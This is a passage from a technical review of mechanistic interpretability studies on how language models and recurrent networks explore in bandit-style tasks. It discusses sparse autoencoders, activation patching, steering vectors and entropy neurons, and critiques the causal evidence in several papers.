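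### From missing knowledge to a choice

The example agent from the earlier sections has an information bonus of 4 points and a decision noise of 4. Suppose it has pulled machine A once and machine B three times, and B has averaged 3 points more. To pick A for the information, the agent has to detect that it has less information about A and assign a value to getting more, here 4 points. It then has to weigh those 4 points against B's 3-point lead, which puts A ahead by 1 point and gives log-odds of 0.25 for choosing A. Finally, the network has to convert this slight preference into a machine's name at its output, and it names A 56% of the time.

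Ablating a component at any of these steps can lower information seeking, so the drop alone doesn't show which step the component serves. Further interventions can distinguish the steps.

| Step | Intervention | Expected result if the component serves this step |
|---|---|---|
| Register what is unknown | Patch from a record with the same averages in which the other machine has fewer pulls | The bonus moves to the other machine. After an ablation, the model can't name the machine with fewer pulls. |
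| Value finding out | Patch between six choices left and one | The bonus grows or shrinks. After an ablation, the model can still name the machine with fewer pulls. |
| Weigh information against reward | Ablate, then vary payouts and pull counts separately | Choices respond less to both, but the model still answers questions about either. |
| Act | Patch between prompts that call for one name or the other for an unrelated reason | The preference between the two names changes in any task. |

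The heads used to answer a question about pull counts may not be the ones that carry the counts to the choice, so a correct answer shows only that the network retains the count somewhere. The network also may not have four separate steps. It could learn to favour the machine with fewer pulls whenever the prompt shows many remaining choices, in which case one component might handle both registering and valuing.

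### Sparse autoencoders

Before testing any step, the experimenter needs a candidate component. Single neurons often make poor candidates because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that approximates a vector of activity $h$ as a sum of a few features:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $d_i$ and an activity $f_i$ that is zero or positive, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training usually minimises

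$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term keeps the reconstruction close to the original, the second keeps most features inactive, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Ideally, one feature is active when A has been pulled only a few times and another when B has given high rewards, even if the same neurons encode both facts.

To find a feature for uncertainty, the experimenter calculates how uncertain a player should be about each option and looks for the feature whose activity correlates best with that number. With thousands of features, some will correlate by chance. If there are 8,192 features and 100 independent records, the best correlation will be nearly 0.4 even if no feature has anything to do with uncertainty.

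A real correlation doesn't show that the model uses the feature. To test this, the experimenter sets $f_i$ to zero, rebuilds the vector and runs the rest of the model on it. The reconstruction is never exact, so the rebuilt vector changes the model's behaviour a little even with every feature left in. A fair baseline is therefore a run with the full reconstruction, or one with a different feature removed.

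### Prediction errors in Llama 3 70B

Early work with this method concerned the reward side of the choice. A learner can correct its value estimates with a temporal-difference error, which compares what it expected with what it received and now expects:

$$\delta = r + \eta \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward the learner expects from action $a$ in state $s$, $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\eta$ discounts later rewards. Suppose a learner expects 5 from going left, receives no immediate reward, and reaches a state worth 8. With $\eta = 0.9$, the error is 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2, so the learner should raise its estimate for going left.

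In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for this quantity in Llama 3 70B. In their main task, the model went left or right into one of two states, then left or right again for a reward. It played 100 games of 30 episodes each. Q-learning, a rule that corrects its values with $\delta$, fitted the model's choices better than a rule that uses only immediate rewards.

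In the 34th of the model's 80 layers, one feature had a correlation of 0.58 with $\delta$. Setting it to zero before each choice made the model earn less and made its choices look less like Q-learning. Zeroing the feature with the lowest correlation in the same layer did not make the choices less like Q-learning. In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents on a grid. Zeroing four features that correlated with the error at 0.75 or more made the predictions clearly worse, while zeroing poorly correlated features from the same layers had little effect.

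This is fairly good evidence that Llama uses the features to learn values from its prompt. However, the control may be weak because the least correlated feature may rarely be active, in which case zeroing it would remove almost nothing.

It is not evidence about information seeking, however, because a prediction error measures how far off the last estimate was, whereas an information bonus depends on how uncertain the learner still is about an option. Much of the exploration also came from the experimental setup, which filled the first 7 episodes of every game with random choices and used a prompt that encouraged Llama to explore early on.

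In a third task, which had no rewards, Llama read a random walk around a network of 15 nodes and predicted each next node. Zeroing the feature that best matched an error in predicting future nodes lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Llama therefore seems to use prediction errors to learn about structure as well as reward, but this task gave it no way to seek information.

### Uncertainty and empowerment in Little Alchemy

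Researchers have also looked for a signal of uncertainty. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, had language models play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which the player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time to discover new ones. Only 3,452 of 259,560 combinations work. In 500 trials, people discovered an average of 42 elements, compared with 25 for Llama 3.1 70B and 177 for the reasoning model o1.

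Pan and colleagues predicted which elements a player would use from two quantities. Empowerment is roughly how many new elements an element can lead to, which is 83 for "human" and 1 for "alien". Uncertainty depends on how often the player has used the element:

$$U_e = \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e + 1}}$$

where $T$ is the number of trials and $t_e$ is the number of times the player has chosen element $e$. After 100 trials, an unused element has an uncertainty of 2.1, and one that the player has used nine times has 0.7. The choices of most models followed uncertainty and hardly depended on empowerment. People used both, and so did o1.

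In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, the feature most correlated with uncertainty was in layer 2 (0.73), while the feature most correlated with empowerment was in layer 72 (0.55). The feature that best predicted the model's choice was in layer 1. Pan and colleagues concluded that the model decides before it has processed empowerment.

These correlations only weakly support that conclusion. The prompt lists all past trials, so an early layer can easily track how often an element's name recurs. A feature that tracks this would correlate with uncertainty and also predict the choice, even if the model only computes the choice in much later layers.

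In the first version of the paper, from January 2025, Pan and colleagues also ran a causal test by setting the best-matching features to zero and letting the models play again. They revised the paper that May, and it appeared at the NeurIPS conference later in the year.

| Model | Uncertainty feature set to zero | Empowerment feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Most trials invalid, with too few valid ones for a regression | Choices depended even less on empowerment |
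| Llama 3.1 8B | Choices depended much less on uncertainty, and the model discovered far fewer elements | Little change |

Zeroing the uncertainty feature in the larger model left too little valid play to measure exploration. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that uncertainty is fundamental to the task. But the result is equally consistent with general damage to the model, because changing activity in layer 2 affects everything after it, and even small adjustments to the feature made the model unable to play properly.

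In the smaller model, removing a signal for uncertainty weakened uncertainty-driven choice, which is closer to the result an experimenter would want. But an ablation that only made the model's choices noisier would also make them depend less on uncertainty. A second regression weight that stayed the same could have ruled this out, as a stable sensitivity to points does in a bandit task. The weight on empowerment was of little use as this check because most models' choices barely depended on empowerment even before ablation. The paper's first version also reports no ablation of random features for comparison.

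The features may not be cleanly separated. Each autoencoder had only as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. The sparsity penalty was also very light, because a heavier one spoiled the reconstruction. A feature that matches uncertainty could therefore also carry much other information that the model needs.

The game also doesn't separate information from reward. Discovering elements is the goal, so empowerment is an estimate of future success and works more like expected reward than like an information bonus.

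### Asking an expert for help

A model that pays for an expert's answer seems to be seeking information it lacks. You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, gave seven open-weight models multiple-choice questions and let them either answer or consult an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point, whoever gave it, and consulting cost a fixed fee and a waiting charge. To maximise its score, a model should consult when

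$$z < a - c - w$$

where $z$ is the model's own chance of being right, $a$ is the expert's accuracy, $c$ is the fee and $w$ is the waiting cost. A model with a 70% chance of being right should pay 0.05 points for an expert who is right 80% of the time, but not 0.2.

This rule contains no information bonus. The expert's answer only affects the current question, so consulting the expert is just another way to try to get that question right. Help-seeking still involves registering what is unknown and weighing a remedy against its drawbacks, so it is relevant to those two steps.

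The researchers used activation patching on three of the models, Qwen3-4B, Gemma-4-E4B-it and SmolLM3-3B. They used 128 questions to choose one layer to patch at the cost figure and one at the last position of the prompt, then tested these sites on 512 new questions from a different collection. Each patch replaced the residual stream with its value for the same question under other costs or wording. From each patch's effect, the researchers subtracted the effect of a random change of equal size. To check the procedure, they also replaced activations with themselves.

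Three models, two positions, three contrasts and two settings gave 36 comparisons. In 18 of them, patches in both directions shifted the preference for consulting as predicted, after correction for multiple tests. Patches for the contrast that introduced a cost did so at both positions in Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. Patches for the contrast that described the cost as a wait did so at the last position in all three models, but not at the cost number. In Gemma, patches at some sites could not have had an effect, because the last 18 layers reuse stored information from earlier layers and never use the later states at non-final positions. An experimenter who missed this might mistake the lack of an effect there for evidence about the mechanism.

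The controls are good, and the sites clearly carry the influence of costs and wording to the decision. But both runs used the same question, so the model had the same information about the answer in each. A component that registers uncertainty would have had similar activity in both runs, and patching would not have revealed it. Activity at the last position may also reflect a decision the model has already largely made.

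The models' behaviour gives more reason to suspect that their requests for expert help follow cues in the prompt. At the highest waiting penalty, even a correct expert answer left the model with −0.5 points or less, yet the seven models still consulted the expert in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases. Adding that the expert would reply after 0 seconds did not change the scoring, but it raised the consultation rate in five of the models by 0.7 to 23 percentage points. Raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should matter a great deal, but it changed the rate by between −4.3 and +5.6 percentage points when consulting carried no penalty.

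Cues can't be the whole explanation, because all seven models consulted more often on questions where they were less confident. You et al. also cite *Causal evidence that language models use confidence to drive behaviour* (Kumaran et al., 2026), which found that confidence-related signals influence whether a model abstains. Abstaining doesn't gather any information, but the same signals might drive requests for help.

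To test this, an experimenter could keep the costs and wording fixed and subtract the model's average activity on questions it is sure of from its average activity on questions it is unsure of. Adding this difference to the model's activity on a question it is sure of should make it ask for help, and removing it on a question it is unsure of should make it answer alone. Both sets of questions would need the same mix of subjects and lengths, because otherwise the difference could reflect those instead of the model's uncertainty.

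### Calling a tool

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more complete account of a related decision. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. Tool calls begin with a special marker token, so the researchers could read the decision from the logits for the first token of the response.

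In layer 24, patching the last position from the "write" prompt into the "discuss" prompt produced a tool call in every held-out pair. Gong and colleagues averaged the difference between the two kinds of prompt over 300 pairs into a single vector. Adding this vector at the same position produced calls on all the prompts that had led to text, and subtracting it prevented all the calls.

The vector also worked outside coding. Once rescaled for each domain, it controlled the decision to search the web, query a database or send an email in every test, while random vectors of the same length never changed that decision. In long customer-service interactions with many tools, subtracting the original vector stopped 36.7% of calls, compared with 1.5% for a random vector. Adding it caused calls on 70.0% of turns where the model would otherwise have replied with text, while a random vector caused none.

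The vector controls web searches, but it may not represent information-seeking specifically. The paired prompts differed in the verb but not in what the model knew, so the vector could represent a decision to call a tool for any reason. That would place it at the last step of the chain.

The rest of the evidence points towards habit. When a request was neutral, the model gave the tool-call marker an average probability of 0.85, mainly because of the template that shows it how to format a call. The probability was near 1 for both neutral and "discuss"-type requests when only the template was in place, and near 0 for both without it. The habit still depends on a relevant request, since empty turns and unrelated questions produced no calls.

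Gong and colleagues propose that verbs like "discuss" suppress this default, while verbs like "write" have little effect on it. They broke down the output of the neuron layers just before layer 24 using transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. Features more active for "discuss"-type requests mostly pushed against calling, and they contributed about twice as much to the difference between the prompts as features more active for "write"-type requests. Setting five of these "discuss" features to zero raised the call rate on "discuss"-type requests to 25.5% with the wording unchanged. Six other models showed the same imbalance.

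This is causal evidence for suppression, though five features explain only part of it. It also means that if removing a component makes the model search the web more often, the component might have been suppressing a habit, and the model's interest in information might be unchanged.

Requests that only imply a need for a tool, such as questions beginning "Is it true that", come closer to cases where the model really lacks knowledge. Subtracting the vector stopped 93.1% of the calls that such requests had produced, but this would also happen if the vector controlled every call, whatever its cause. A better test would ask the same question with and without the answer in the prompt. A component that detects missing information should respond differently in the two cases.

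### Switching between categories

When people list animals, they tend to name several from one category, such as farm animals, before moving to another. Psychologists compare this to an animal foraging in one patch until food runs low, and they call staying exploitation and switching exploration. In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) found a similar pattern in five language models with two to nine billion parameters.

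They used the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a middle layer into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. Among the 25 strongest words, they counted the animals in the current category that the model had not yet named. The fewer there were, the more likely the model was to switch categories. In all but the last fifth of Gemma-2-9B's layers, this count predicted switching better than the total number of animals left in the category. In two other models, it was the better predictor only in the last fifth of the layers, and in Qwen2.5-7B it was not better in any layer.

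Leckie and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict, from activity just before an animal's name, whether the model was about to switch. In Gemma-2-9B, given one switch and one non-switch, the classifier ranked the switch higher about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They turned the classifier into a single direction and steered along it at layer 26. Steering towards switching raised the switch rate from 29% of opportunities to 70%, and steering against it lowered the rate to 7%.

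Steering with the same strength along random directions at right angles to the switching direction served as a control. At the most effective layers, the switching direction changed the switch rate more than these controls did in every model, so its effect does not come only from disturbing the network. Steering against switching worked less well in one Llama model.

The paper describes it as governing a balance between exploration and exploitation. This is reasonable in the foraging sense, but the task gives the model nothing to find out. The model already knows the animals, no animal earns more than another, and naming one reveals nothing about the rest. The model could switch categories because the current one has run out, which lowers the value of staying, rather than because it places a bonus on the unknown.

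Avoiding repetition is another plausible explanation. In the sample output with steering against switching, the model names cow and goat four times each in its first 21 animals. The intervention may have weakened whatever stops the model from repeating itself, which would let it stay in a category longer. Activity along the direction also grew as the model named more animals from one category, as both explanations predict. To distinguish between the explanations, an experimenter could prepare lists that end with four animals from the same category, using some categories with many common animals left and others with few. If the activity is the same for both kinds of category, it more likely tracks repetition than depletion.

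Steering could also increase switches by making the models' word choices more random. The models gave lower probability to the animals they switched to, so flattening the next-word probabilities would make switches more frequent. Comparing the spread of those probabilities with and without steering would show how much of the effect comes from added randomness. Steering along a random direction with equal strength doesn't control for this unless it flattens the probabilities by a similar amount.

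### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have removed a candidate uncertainty signal from a model in a bandit task and shown that the information bonus β falls while the value gain γ and the decision noise τ stay the same. The experiment seems feasible with existing methods. A small network trained on bandits would be a better first subject than a large language model, because many language models explore so little that there may be no bonus to remove. With a language model, the options should again have random strings as names.

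The experimenter would first write two groups of records, one in which machine A has fewer pulls and one in which machine B does, with the same payout averages appearing equally often in both. The difference between the model's average activity on the two groups gives a direction for which machine is less familiar, and any effect of the payout averages cancels out.

In the main test, the experimenter would use new records, hold the activity along the direction at its overall average so that it no longer depends on the record, and fit the log-odds again. For the example agent, the coefficients before this change are 0.25 per point of reward and 1.0 for information. If the direction supplies only the bonus, the reward coefficient stays at 0.25 and the information coefficient falls to zero. Since choices identify only β/τ and γ/τ, a change in τ could stay hidden if γ changed by the same proportion,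 but that is unlikely.

A real result would probably be less tidy. Suppose the model's sensitivity to points fell by 40%, from 0.25 to 0.15, and its sensitivity to information fell by 70%, from 1.0 to 0.3. The reward it gives up for information would then drop from 1.0/0.25 = 4 points to 0.3/0.15 = 2 points. General damage that weakened both sensitivities equally would have left it at 4, so part of the effect is specific to information. Ablating random directions that disturb the activity by the same amount would show whether such a difference between the two losses is unusual.

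The records also have to exclude the alternative explanations that affect the studies of related behaviour:

- The prompt never mentions exploring, and its wording is the same in every game, so the model can't be following an instruction or a cost cue.
- The last dictated pull is of the less familiar machine in half the records. Otherwise, a model that simply avoids repeating its last choice would appear to have a bonus.
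- The less familiar machine has each name and each position equally often, so a habit of giving one answer cancels out.

Even a clean ablation result might come from a component that counts pulls rather than one that tracks uncertainty. Pull count and uncertainty are equivalent when every machine's payouts scatter by the same known amount, as in the usual Horizon Task. To separate them, the experimenter could train the network on machines that differ in how much their payouts scatter. Three payouts of 35, 50 and 65 then leave more doubt about a machine's average than three of 49, 50 and 51. An uncertainty signal should be stronger for the first machine, and that machine's bonus should be larger. If neither the signal nor the bonus differs between the two machines, the model is counting pulls.

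To test whether the signal is sufficient, the experimenter could take the activity along the direction from a record in which A is less familiar and insert it into one where both machines have been pulled equally often. If the signal is sufficient, the model should favour A about as much as it does when A really is less familiar, and it should still switch to B once B's payouts are more than 4 points higher. If it keeps choosing A however much more B pays, the direction more likely acts on the choice itself, as the tool-call vector seems to.

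## Tracing stochastic choices to components

An information bonus favours the less familiar option, so an experimenter can look for its source by changing which option is less familiar. Random exploration is harder to trace because it favours no option, and a model's choices can vary for several unrelated reasons, some outside the network. The experimenter must find the source of the variation before deciding what to ablate. In language models, the best candidates are entropy neurons, which make the output probabilities more or less even while mostly preserving their order. Researchers have ablated these neurons in text prediction and question answering, but apparently not in a bandit task.

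### Where variable choices come from

Suppose a model picks machine A in 60 of 100 games. At least five causes could produce this result, and each needs its own test. Two of the tests use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. A seed is the number a program uses to generate its random draws.

| Cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The sampler draws a token at random | Repeat the same prompt with greedy decoding or a fixed seed | The choice is the same every time |
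| A component narrows the gaps between logits | Ablate the component and read the exact output probabilities | All log-odds grow by about the same factor |
| Noise enters the hidden activity | Repeat the same record with the injected noise switched off | The output probabilities stop varying between runs |
| The model values both machines almost equally | Widen the gap between their payouts | The model picks the better machine nearly every time |
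| A deterministic rule depends on irrelevant details | With greedy decoding, repeat the prompt exactly, then change an irrelevant detail | Exact repeats give the same choice, but the changed prompt often gives another |

Checking the model's exact probabilities is the quickest way to narrow down why its choices vary. If the model gives A a probability near 0.6 in every game, the sampler turns a slight preference into varied choices. If the probability is near 1 in 60 games and near 0 in the other 40, the model is responding to some difference between the games.

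When the experimenter can't read the probabilities, fixed seeds make a comparison more precise. The sampler in effect draws a number between 0 and 1 and chooses A if the number is below P(A). If an ablation lowers P(A) from 0.731 to 0.622 and the intact and ablated networks use the same seed, their choices differ only when the number falls between those two values, which happens in 10.9% of games. With independent draws, their choices would differ in 44% of games, mostly by chance. Injected noise needs a separate seed, because fixing both sources of randomness at once would hide which one matters.

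Widening the payout gap shows whether near-random choices come from indifference or from noise. With equal information about both machines, the example agent, which has a decision noise of 4, picks the better machine 52.5% of the time when it leads by 0.4 points and 98.2% when it leads by 16. With a decision noise of 16, those figures would be 50.6% and 73.1%, but a loss of sensitivity to points would produce the same pattern.

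Researchers usually summarise how variable a set of choices is by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of option $k$. Entropy is 0 when one option is certain and 0.69 when two options are equally likely.

The effects of the sampler and the network are harder to separate in long responses. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that the entropy of Llama-3.1-70B's next-token probabilities fell as the model wrote at low temperatures and rose as it wrote at a high one. The paper suggests that surprising input makes the model less certain about what comes next, and that a sampler at low temperature rarely produces surprising tokens. The sampler's earlier draws therefore affect how certain the model is when it answers. To isolate the immediate effect of an ablation, the experimenter can give the intact and ablated models the same written reasoning and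 compare only their final answers.

### How an entropy neuron flattens the output

A neuron in the last layer can raise or lower the logits of particular tokens. It can also change the scale of all the logits at once, because most language models normalise the residual stream before computing them. Leaving out some learned constants, the logit of token $k$ is

$$z_k = \frac{w_k \cdot (x - \bar{x})}{s}$$

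where $x$ is the residual stream after the last layer, $\bar{x}$ is the average of its entries and $s$ is their standard deviation. The vector $w_k$ is the row for token $k$ in the output matrix, which turns the residual stream into logits. An entropy neuron affects the result in four steps:

1. The neuron adds a vector to $x$ in a direction that the output matrix nearly ignores, so the numerator hardly changes for any token.
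2. The added vector increases the spread of the entries of $x$, which raises $s$.
3. Dividing by a larger $s$ shrinks every logit by the same factor.
4. Softmax turns the smaller gaps between logits into more even probabilities.

Suppose $s$ is 3 and three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. An entropy neuron then adds variation with a standard deviation of 5.2 in an ignored direction at right angles to everything else in $x$. The squared standard deviations add, so $s$ becomes $\sqrt{9 + 27} = 6$ and all the logits halve.

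| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 86.7% | 2 | 66.5% |
| Second | 2 | 11.7% | 1 | 24.5% |
| Third | 0 | 1.6% | 0 | 9.0% |

The order of the tokens stays the same, but the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83. Greedy decoding would not reveal the change.

In a two-machine game, doubling $s$ halves the log-odds of choosing A over B, whether the preference came from payouts or from an information bonus. This has the same effect as doubling the decision noise τ in the choice model, or setting the sampler's temperature to 2. Unlike a fixed temperature, the neuron's activity can vary from prompt to prompt. If it were high when many choices remained and low when only one did, the neuron would produce the pattern psychologists call random exploration.

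### Evidence that entropy neurons work through the normalisation

Earlier work had found neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 that had large output weights, which training normally discourages, yet hardly seemed to affect any token. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained how these "entropy neurons" could matter. They ranked the 768 directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream by how strongly the output matrix passes them on, and found that the matrix passes on almost nothing along the last dozen or so. The entropy neurons wrote almost exclusively into those directions.

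To test causation, they replaced a neuron's activity with its mean and measured the change in the model's loss, which is the penalty for giving the true next token a low probability. They then repeated the ablation while holding $s$ at its original value. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. For some of those six, holding $s$ fixed removed most of the effect.

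This result also shows how an experimenter could miss such neurons. A common shortcut multiplies a component's output by the output matrix to see which tokens it promotes. This treats $s$ as a constant, so an entropy neuron would look unimportant.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered the model's entropy by over 3% while changing its loss by only 0.1%. In versions of the model fine-tuned to run without LayerNorm, ablating the same neurons left the loss almost unchanged. Those versions were also overconfident. Losing the neurons' effect could not fully explain this, so other mechanisms probably also help set a model's confidence.

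Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B as well. They also described token frequency neurons, which change confidence by shifting the output probabilities towards or away from each token's frequency in general text. In a bandit task, such a neuron could change the spread of the choices and create a preference for one machine's name if that name's tokens are more common. The experimenter would need to swap the names to tell these effects apart.

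### What makes entropy neurons active

One of the neurons seems to work as a hedge. On ordinary text, it slightly raised GPT-2 small's loss when the model was right but prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong.

In the clearest example, Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100 tokens of text and measured the model's predictions on the second pass, where it can predict the next token by copying. When they stopped the neuron's activity from rising above its first-pass average during this pass, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. The same intervention on two other entropy neurons slightly raised the entropy, so an experimenter can't assume that every entropy neuron makes the output more variable.

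Copying depends on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled three of these heads by forcing them to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activity fell nearly to its level on the first pass through the text. The neuron therefore responds at least partly to a signal that the text is repeating.

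A bandit prompt also repeats the same two names and the same phrasing for every pull. An entropy neuron might become more active as the record grows because the text repeats more. Someone comparing short records with long ones could mistake this for a response to what the model has learned about the machines. Prompts that differ only in the number of choices left avoid the problem, because they contain the same amount of repetition.

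### Entropy neurons in copying and question answering

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether entropy neurons restrain copying from the prompt when it contradicts what a model has learned. A typical prompt stated that Paris is the capital of Italy and then asked the model to complete the same sentence. The researchers replaced the entropy neurons' activity with its average over the dataset and recorded whether the model then gave the false answer from the prompt, the answer it had learned, or something else.

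The effects were small. In Phi-1.5, ablating 12 entropy neurons turned 2.5% of the "something else" answers into copies from the prompt, compared with an average of 0.3% for 100 random sets of the same size. It turned only 0.4% of the learned answers into copies, compared with 0.2% for the random sets. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of answers moved towards copying. The total number of changed answers in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2 was at about the 99th percentile of the random sets. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B it was at the 91st and 92.5th percentiles, which is much weaker evidence.

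Tighidet and colleagues used greedy decoding, so a neuron that only shrank all the logits by the same factor could not have changed any answer. The changes they saw must come from something else the neurons do, such as their small direct effects on particular tokens. If ablating the same neurons changed a few bandit choices under greedy decoding, that would be evidence that the model's preference between machines had changed, not its decision noise.

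In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) ablated entropy neurons in three models as they answered questions about a passage. Replacing the activity of the top 30 entropy neurons with its mean consistently lowered the entropy of the answers, but doing the same to 50 random neurons from the same layer had almost no effect.

The random set was the larger of the two, so the number of neurons removed can't explain the result. However, the sets were not matched for how strongly their neurons write to the residual stream.

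Kuleshova and colleagues also found that induction heads have two opposing effects on confidence. Among correct answers given while these heads were active, ablating the top five heads raised both entropy and loss, so the heads normally make the model more confident. The same ablation lowered the activity of the entropy neurons, which make the model less confident. These two effects partly cancel out, leaving an overall rise in entropy. In a bandit model, ablating a head that retrieves past payouts could similarly remove both the evidence for the better machine and a signal that moderates the model's confidence in it.

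### Entropic Activation Steering

*Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare, 2024) is the study most relevant to random exploration. It steered a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, during a bandit task. The model wrote a short thought before each choice between two buttons, whose payouts varied with a standard deviation of 10. It usually settled on one button after a few rounds, even when both paid 100 points on average.

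To measure how variable a choice was, Rahn and colleagues generated 25 responses to the same prompt and calculated the entropy of the buttons chosen. They used these entropies to build a steering vector:

$$u = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k \sum_t h_t^k\,(z_t^k - \bar{z}^k)$$

Here $h_t^k$ is the entropy of the choice in round $t$ of run $k$, and $z_t^k$ is the model's activity in a middle layer at the last token of that prompt. The average activity over the run is $\bar{z}^k$, and $Z$ is the sum of all the entropies. If every round in a run had the same entropy, the run would contribute nothing. If a run has two rounds with entropies of 0.6 and 0.1, and their activities along some direction are 3 and 1, the differences from the average are 1 and −1. The weighted sum is then 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the vector points towards the activity of the higher-entropy round.

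Adding a multiple of this vector at every token the model wrote greatly increased the entropy of its choices. In full games, the steered model took much longer to settle on one button. A vector with the same entries in shuffled order had no such effect. Vectors built from the button game also worked when the prompt described slot machines, and the method worked on a second model, DBRX.

Raising the temperature had almost no effect on the entropy of the choices until the responses became unusable. To see why, Rahn and colleagues generated 20 continuations from each point in the model's response in an example run. In round 4, the wording of the thought still affected which button the model would choose. By round 17 it no longer did, so more varied wording would not have led to more varied choices. A higher temperature also has little effect on the choice itself when the model gives one button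 a very high probability. If the log-odds of one button are 10, doubling the temperature reduces them to 5, and the sampler still picks that button 99.3% of the time.

Steering also changed what the model wrote. The words most characteristic of its unsteered thoughts included "reinforces", "maximize" and "superior", while those of its steered thoughts included "variance", "volatile" and "uncertainty". In one example, the steered model chose to press the other button once more to determine whether to explore further.

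Rahn and colleagues' experiments show that a direction in the model's activity controls how variable its choices are. They conclude that the model explicitly represents uncertainty about its decisions, but the direction may instead represent having seen few results. Entropy fell quickly over the course of a game, so the vector that defines the direction gives the most weight to early rounds. Adding it could therefore make the model act as though the game had just begun. Comparing rounds with equally long records but different entropies would separate these explanations.

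It is also unclear which kind of exploration increased. The study measured the entropy of the choices without varying payouts and familiarity separately, so its results can't distinguish a larger information bonus from greater decision noise. The steered thoughts sound more like information-seeking than noise, but such statements are weak evidence. Running the Horizon Task with the steering on and off would help to distinguish the two.

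### Computation noise in recurrent networks

Some researchers add noise inside a network. Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, trained recurrent networks on a restless bandit, in which the payouts of four arms drift over 300 trials. They compared 24 designs, which combined two types of recurrent unit, two training algorithms and three settings for a training bonus that encourages varied choices, each with and without computation noise. This noise is added to the network's hidden activity and is stronger when that activity changes more from one trial to the next.

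The best design was an LSTM with computation noise and no bonus for varied choices. Thirty networks of this design performed about as well as 31 men who played the same game, but the networks switched arms in 14.5% of trials and the men in 31.5%.

Tuzsus and colleagues fitted 21 choice models to find out why. The model that best described the men included a bonus for uncertain arms and a tendency to repeat recent choices, while the best model for the networks included only the tendency to repeat. With the fuller model fitted to both groups, the median bonus was 1.32 for the men and −0.23 for the networks, which suggests that the networks slightly avoided uncertain arms. That estimate is less certain than it would be if the researchers had dictated the pulls, because in free play the uncertain arms are usually also the ones that paid badly. The tendency to repeat was also stronger in the networks,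 at 16.6 compared with 9.7 in the men.

By the usual estimate, the networks also had more decision noise than the men, about 8.8 points compared with 5.7. Yet the model correctly predicted 79% of the networks' choices and only 67% of the men's. Tuzsus and colleagues attribute this to the networks' much larger repetition term. Estimated noise is always relative to the other terms in the model, so a higher value does not necessarily mean less predictable choices.

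The networks mostly switched when expected rewards were low, usually after a poor payout. From the hidden activity, the researchers could predict the chosen arm with 99.6% accuracy when a network stayed and 70% when it switched (chance was 25%). They infer that switching is not entirely random. This is good evidence against a sampler that picks arms at the output independently of the hidden activity. It does not rule out the injected noise as the cause of switching, because that noise is part of the hidden activity and could already have determined which arm the network would choose.

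The comparison between designs does not show whether noise causes the switches either. Tuzsus and colleagues varied the noise during training rather than ablating it in a trained network, so their result shows only that training with noise can produce a better player. To test whether noise causes the switches, an experimenter would have to run a trained network on the same records with its noise on and with it off.

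Switching the noise off can itself impair a network. Eckstein (2026), in *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, found that some recurrent networks work best with about as much noise as they had in training. This typically happened when the noise entered before a unit's nonlinear function, whereas networks with noise added after it worked best without any.

Removing noise from a unit can shift its average output as well as remove the variation. Suppose a unit passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones. If its input is 0 and the added noise is equally often +1 and −1, it outputs 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.5. Without the noise, it always outputs 0, but later units may have learned to rely on the average of 0.5.

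An experimenter could avoid the shift by averaging each unit's output over many noise draws before passing it on. If the choices then become consistent while the network still tracks the payouts, the noise was probably causing the variation. Reducing the noise in small steps would also show whether performance suddenly breaks down. Eckstein studied continuous-time recurrent networks, so we don't yet know whether an LSTM with computation noise has the same problem.

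### Deterministic choices that look random

A network can also produce varied choices without any noise. Rentschler and Roberts trained a three-billion-parameter language model to predict the value of each arm in a three-armed bandit and choose the arm with the highest prediction. Nothing in the training rewarded exploration. In one version, the objective ignored rewards after the current episode, so gathering information for later episodes brought no benefit. This version still did about as well as the one trained to consider later rewards.

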